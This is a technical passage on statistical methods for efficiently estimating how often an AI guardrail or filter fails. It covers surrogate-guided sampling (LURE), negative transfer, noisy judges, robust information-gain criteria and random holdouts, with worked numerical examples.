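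LURE can still be less accurate than uniform sampling. On exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right only 42% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. When it was the surrogate for testing the 70-billion-parameter version, LURE's squared error at 300 labels was 40% higher than that of uniform sampling. Uniform sampling would have matched LURE's error with about 215 labels, although Berrada and colleagues describe such failures as graceful.

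On the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the same small surrogate's scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the large model's actual losses. Its choices were effectively random, but the weights still varied, which is probably why it did worse than uniform sampling there.

### Borrowing from unlike models

Suppose earlier guardrails blocked all of 1,000 rare-language requests, and the evaluator pools those results with 20 new probes, of which the new guardrail misses eight. The pooled miss rate is 0.8%, although the new results alone suggest 40%. If each old result counts for only a hundredth of a new one, the pooled rate is 27%. The estimate depends mostly on how relevant the evaluator assumes the old guardrails are, and the pooled rate doesn't show that assumption.

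Huang and colleagues call the harm from irrelevant data "negative transfer". They built priors for ProEval by pairing each of four target models with one other model at a time, and found that a bad match could make the error up to 100 times larger. Pairings with Gemma 3 12B produced errors above 10 points, and those with GPT-3.5 Turbo produced errors above 7 points. The closely related Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B predicted each other to within one point.

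ProEval's filter is meant to prevent this. It reduces each model's results on other benchmarks to a few dimensions, then clusters the models by fitting a mixture of normal distributions. Only models in the target's cluster contribute to the prior. The rule against estimating from fewer than three models makes sense for a guardrail unlike anything the evaluator has tested before.

The filter matters less with many source models, because one bad model then has little influence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error over nine datasets was 1.5 points with the filter and 1.9 points with every available model in the prior. The filtered version was better on five datasets and worse on two. These are single runs for one target, so the difference could be luck.

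The filter also can't detect a difference that appears only in the new test. A new guardrail may behave like its predecessors on every earlier benchmark and still fail in the rare language. The filter would put it in their cluster and assign it the same confidence it assigns to them.

### Wrong labels

LURE's weights correct for how the evaluator chose the probes, but not for the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of passes as failures, the filter's estimated failure rate averages 2.3% instead of 1.3%, however the evaluator samples.

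Wrong labels can also increase the variance, especially when the surrogate is good. Suppose a surrogate predicts failure for the 130 requests that the filter misses and gives the rest a 0.01% chance of failure. With a perfect judge, active testing would have a standard error of 0.08 points. With the judge that wrongly fails 1% of passes, the standard error rises to 1.06 points, the same as uniform sampling with that judge. The false failures occur mostly among requests that the surrogate predicts will pass, where each one has a large weight. A cruder surrogate based only on the three groups' miss rates would do slightly better, at 0.98 points.

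The worst result reported by Berrada and colleagues came from the film reviews of the SST-2 dataset, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as both surrogate and target. The squared error of surrogate-guided sampling was 1.1 times that of uniform sampling at 50 labels, 2.3 times at 200 and 3.4 times at 400. These are medians over repeated runs. As in the failed-surrogate example, a typical run probably missed the few points with large weights, so its error fell more slowly than uniform sampling's as labels accumulated.

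To find the cause, Berrada and colleagues looked at the reviews on which the target had the highest losses. They found that 75% of the 45 reviews with a loss above 5 had the wrong label, as did 67% of the 136 with a loss above 3. Removing the 45 from the pool of 10,000 reduced the problem, and removing all 136, about 1% of the pool, eliminated it.

This diagnosis doesn't provide a ready fix, because finding high-loss points this way requires labels for the whole pool. About a third of the 136 points also had correct labels, so removing all of them hides some of the model's real mistakes. The smaller 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had worked well as a surrogate on the same reviews, and Berrada and colleagues suggest that a less powerful surrogate may be better when labels are unreliable.

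### What a probe is worth when the surrogate is wrong

Ordinary expected information gain averages over results that the surrogate itself predicts, so it can't show how much a wrong surrogate would mislead the evaluator. Catanach and Das propose the expected generalised information gain, or EGIG, which averages over the true process instead:

$$\mathrm{EGIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y \sim \text{truth}}\left[\log\frac{p(y \mid \theta, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right].$$

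The probabilities inside the logarithm still come from the surrogate. A negative EGIG means the evaluator can expect to be further from the truth after the probe than before.

Suppose the miss rate for paraphrased requests is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The expected information gain from one probe is 0.032 bits. But if the judge wrongly marks 5% of passes as failures and the surrogate doesn't account for this, the EGIG is −0.009 bits, because the false failures make the 10% rate look too plausible. In the rare language, where the two possible rates are 40% and 1%, the gain falls from 0.206 to 0.111 bits but stays positive, because false failures are harder to mistake for a 40% miss rate.

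Nobody knows the true process, so the evaluator has to compute EGIG for a set of plausible alternatives, or check how quickly it changes as the model departs from the assumed one. Catanach and Das took the second approach for a simplified F-16 aircraft, choosing what an extra sensor should measure. Sensitivity to model error varied about fourfold between designs, while ordinary information gain varied much less. An engineer could therefore choose a considerably more robust design and lose little information. Catanach and Das haven't tried the criterion on language models.

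### Discounting each result

Robust design methods allow for errors in the surrogate when scoring experiments. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats design as a game. The experimenter chooses an experiment, and an imagined opponent then changes how the data arise to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The opponent must keep the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the experimenter's model within a fixed limit. The best experiment has the highest information gain in this worst case.

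The solution is a known quantity called Sibson's mutual information. For a probe with a few possible results, it is

$$I_\alpha(x) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\left(\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,x)^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary EIG. Lower values express more distrust, and at zero no experiment is worth anything. The evaluator also has to update beliefs with the discounted probability, so that

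$$p(\theta \mid y, x) \propto p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,x)^\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, eight failures in 20 probes count as much as four in ten.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested this on linear regression and on A/B testing, where the real data varied more than the model assumed. In the A/B test, the typical error of the estimates fell from 0.106 with the ordinary method to 0.071 with $\alpha$ near 0.1. More than half of that gain also appeared with randomly chosen designs, so that part came from discounting the results rather than from choosing better experiments. In the regression, the error with the best designs fell only from 0.257 to 0.247.

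The robust criterion can produce extreme designs. With 100 subjects to divide between two groups, the ordinary criterion put 41 in group A, while the robust one put none there for values of $\alpha$ below about 0.15. The average error was still lower, but a similar allocation in a guardrail test would leave one group of requests untested. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case designs can be too cautious and that setting $\alpha$ as data arrive is still an open problem. They also leave robust sequential design, which an adaptive guardrail test needs, for later work.

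Barlas and colleagues reach a similar rule by replacing the probability of a result with a loss function $\ell_\theta(x,y)$, which measures how badly a setting $\theta$ fits it. The updated beliefs are the Gibbs posterior,

$$\pi(\theta \mid y, x) \propto p(\theta)\,e^{-\omega\ell_\theta(x,y)},$$

where the learning rate $\omega$ sets how much each result counts. Their score, the Gibbs expected information gain, is

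$$\mathrm{GEIG}(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\theta\mid y,x)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big], \qquad \pi(y\mid x) \propto \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,e^{-\omega\ell_\theta(x,y)}.$$

This score measures how far each result would move the evaluator's beliefs, and gives less weight to results that fit every plausible setting badly. If the loss is the negative log probability and $\omega = 1$, the score becomes the ordinary EIG. Keeping that loss but lowering $\omega$ gives the same discounted update as the maximin method, though the two scores can still lead to different choices of experiment.

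The method was most useful against outliers. In a simulated drug trial with many outliers, it predicted better than ordinary Bayesian design, but it did worse when the model was right because it learned more slowly. When the task was to locate two hidden signal sources, it helped with outliers but not with a mildly wrong noise model. The loss function that did best in most of these tests requires differentiating with respect to the result, which isn't possible when the result is pass or fail. A guardrail evaluator would have to use the simpler version with a lower $\omega$, and there is no established way to choose $\omega$ before seeing any data.

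Discounting works well against the careless judge. With $\omega = 0.5$, probing a paraphrased request gains the evaluator 0.013 bits, whereas without discounting the same probe misled the evaluator by 0.009 bits. An evaluator who knew the judge's error rate and included it in the surrogate would gain 0.015 bits.

It is the wrong remedy for an overconfident prior, because the evaluator then learns less from results that contradict the prior. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 3% chance that the rare-language miss rate is 40%, and otherwise expects it to be 1%. The table compares a rare-language probe with a paraphrase probe.

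| Belief about the miss rate | Ordinary EIG (bits) | Maximin score, $\alpha=0.5$ | Gibbs score, $\omega=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare language: 40% (3% likely) or 1% (97% likely) | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Paraphrased: 10% or 1%, equal odds | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.036 |

Ordinary EIG ranks the rare language first, while both robust scores rank the paraphrases first. One failure in the rare language would raise the chance of the 40% rate from 3% to 55% without discounting, but only to 16% with it, so discounting makes a probe that might reveal the hole look less worthwhile. A regression experiment by Barlas and colleagues illustrates the same weakness. They deliberately set the true values far from those expected under the prior, and lowering the learning rate could make predictions worse.

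These studies did not test either method on language models. On this evidence, both methods are better suited to tests with an unreliable judge than to searches for an unexpected weakness in the guardrail.

### Probing where the surrogate is surest

An evaluator can also choose probes specifically to catch the surrogate making a mistake. The expected discriminatory information of Catanach and Das compares the surrogate's prediction $p(y\mid x)$ with that of an alternative model $p^*(y \mid x)$:

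$$\mathrm{EDI}(x) = \sum_y p^*(y\mid x)\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

One measure of a probe is the average evidence it would provide against the surrogate if the alternative were true. In one example, an engineer models a single mass on a spring, but a second, hidden mass may also be present. Measuring only velocity gave the most information about the visible mass, but measuring a mixture of position and velocity made the hidden one easier to detect.

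For the filter, a simple alternative is that any group might have a miss rate of 10%. The surrogate predicts miss rates of 0.5% for plain requests, 5% for paraphrases and 0.01% for the rare language, so a probe has an EDI of 0.30, 0.03 and 0.86 bits respectively. The evaluator would therefore probe the rare language, where the surrogate's prediction is most confident, without needing to suspect that language beforehand. Five probes there would find a failure 92% of the time, while the surrogate predicts a chance of only about one in 2,000.

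The drawback is that the surrogate may be confident because it is right, and a probe that confirms an accurate prediction adds little to the estimate. The evaluator would therefore want to limit such checks to a few per group. The calculation also works only if the rare language forms a recognisable group, because the score can't single out its requests if they are scattered among the plain ones. Catanach and Das tried EDI only on the spring system.

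### Updating the surrogate during the test

Retraining on new results can correct a surrogate, provided the evaluator keeps testing situations where the surrogate predicts no failures. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines retraining with this kind of sampling. Its surrogate is a neural network trained on a different agent from the one under test. A fixed share $\varepsilon$ of tests come at random from ordinary situations, and the rest come from situations where the predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold.

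Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the surrogate separates failures from passes. During 150,000 tests with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it rose in all three simulated tasks: from 0.08 to 0.16 for chasing prey, from 0.12 to 0.59 for moving to landmarks without collisions, and from 0.18 to 0.27 for walking on two legs.

In the chasing task, the final score depended on the share of tests chosen at random. It was 0.127 with no random tests, 0.145 with 5%, 0.156 with 20% and 0.149 with 50%. Without random tests, the surrogate mostly learned more about failures it could already predict.

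Retraining a network this way isn't feasible on a small budget. It happened once every 5,000 tests, so an evaluation with 200 probes would end long before the first update. For smaller budgets, Yang, Xu and colleagues keep several trained surrogates and adjust mainly how much each contributes to the prediction. On all three tasks, this scored higher after 10,000 tests than retraining a single network did, with 0.146 against 0.104 in the chasing task and 0.541 against 0.213 in the landmark task. But one of the three surrogates had been trained on the agent under test, so the method only had to identify which one predicted best. A developer testing a new guardrail has no such surrogate. These experiments also involved simulated agents, not language models.

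### A random holdout

The simplest safeguard is to reserve some probes, draw them uniformly at random from the pool without using the surrogate, and compare their results with the surrogate's predictions.

A small holdout is a poor way to correct the average. With fifty random probes, the estimate of the surrogate's error has a standard error of 1.6 points, four times the 0.4-point bias in the filter example. The correction would make the estimate worse on average until the holdout reached about 800 probes.

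Looking at where the failures occur is more useful than counting them. The surrogate predicted an average of 0.45 failures among the 50 probes and the true average is 0.65, a difference too small to detect with so few probes. But a single failure in the rare language would be almost conclusive evidence that the surrogate is wrong, because the surrogate gives it a probability of one in 10,000. Fifty random probes will usually miss that language's failures, and a 95% chance of finding one requires about 750.

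If the evaluator controls the selection chances, mixing uniform draws into active testing works better than keeping them separate. A separate holdout of 100 probes has a standard error of 1.13 points. Mixing 100 uniform draws with 100 guided ones and weighting them all together lowers the standard error to 0.85 points with the wrong surrogate and 0.65 with the right one. A search still needs a separate holdout, because its results can't be reweighted.

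A holdout is better at detecting a bad judge. If a machine judge wrongly fails 5% of passes, a person who rechecks 50 randomly chosen passes has a 92% chance of finding at least one such mistake. The recheck would cost about $250 at the prices in the first section.
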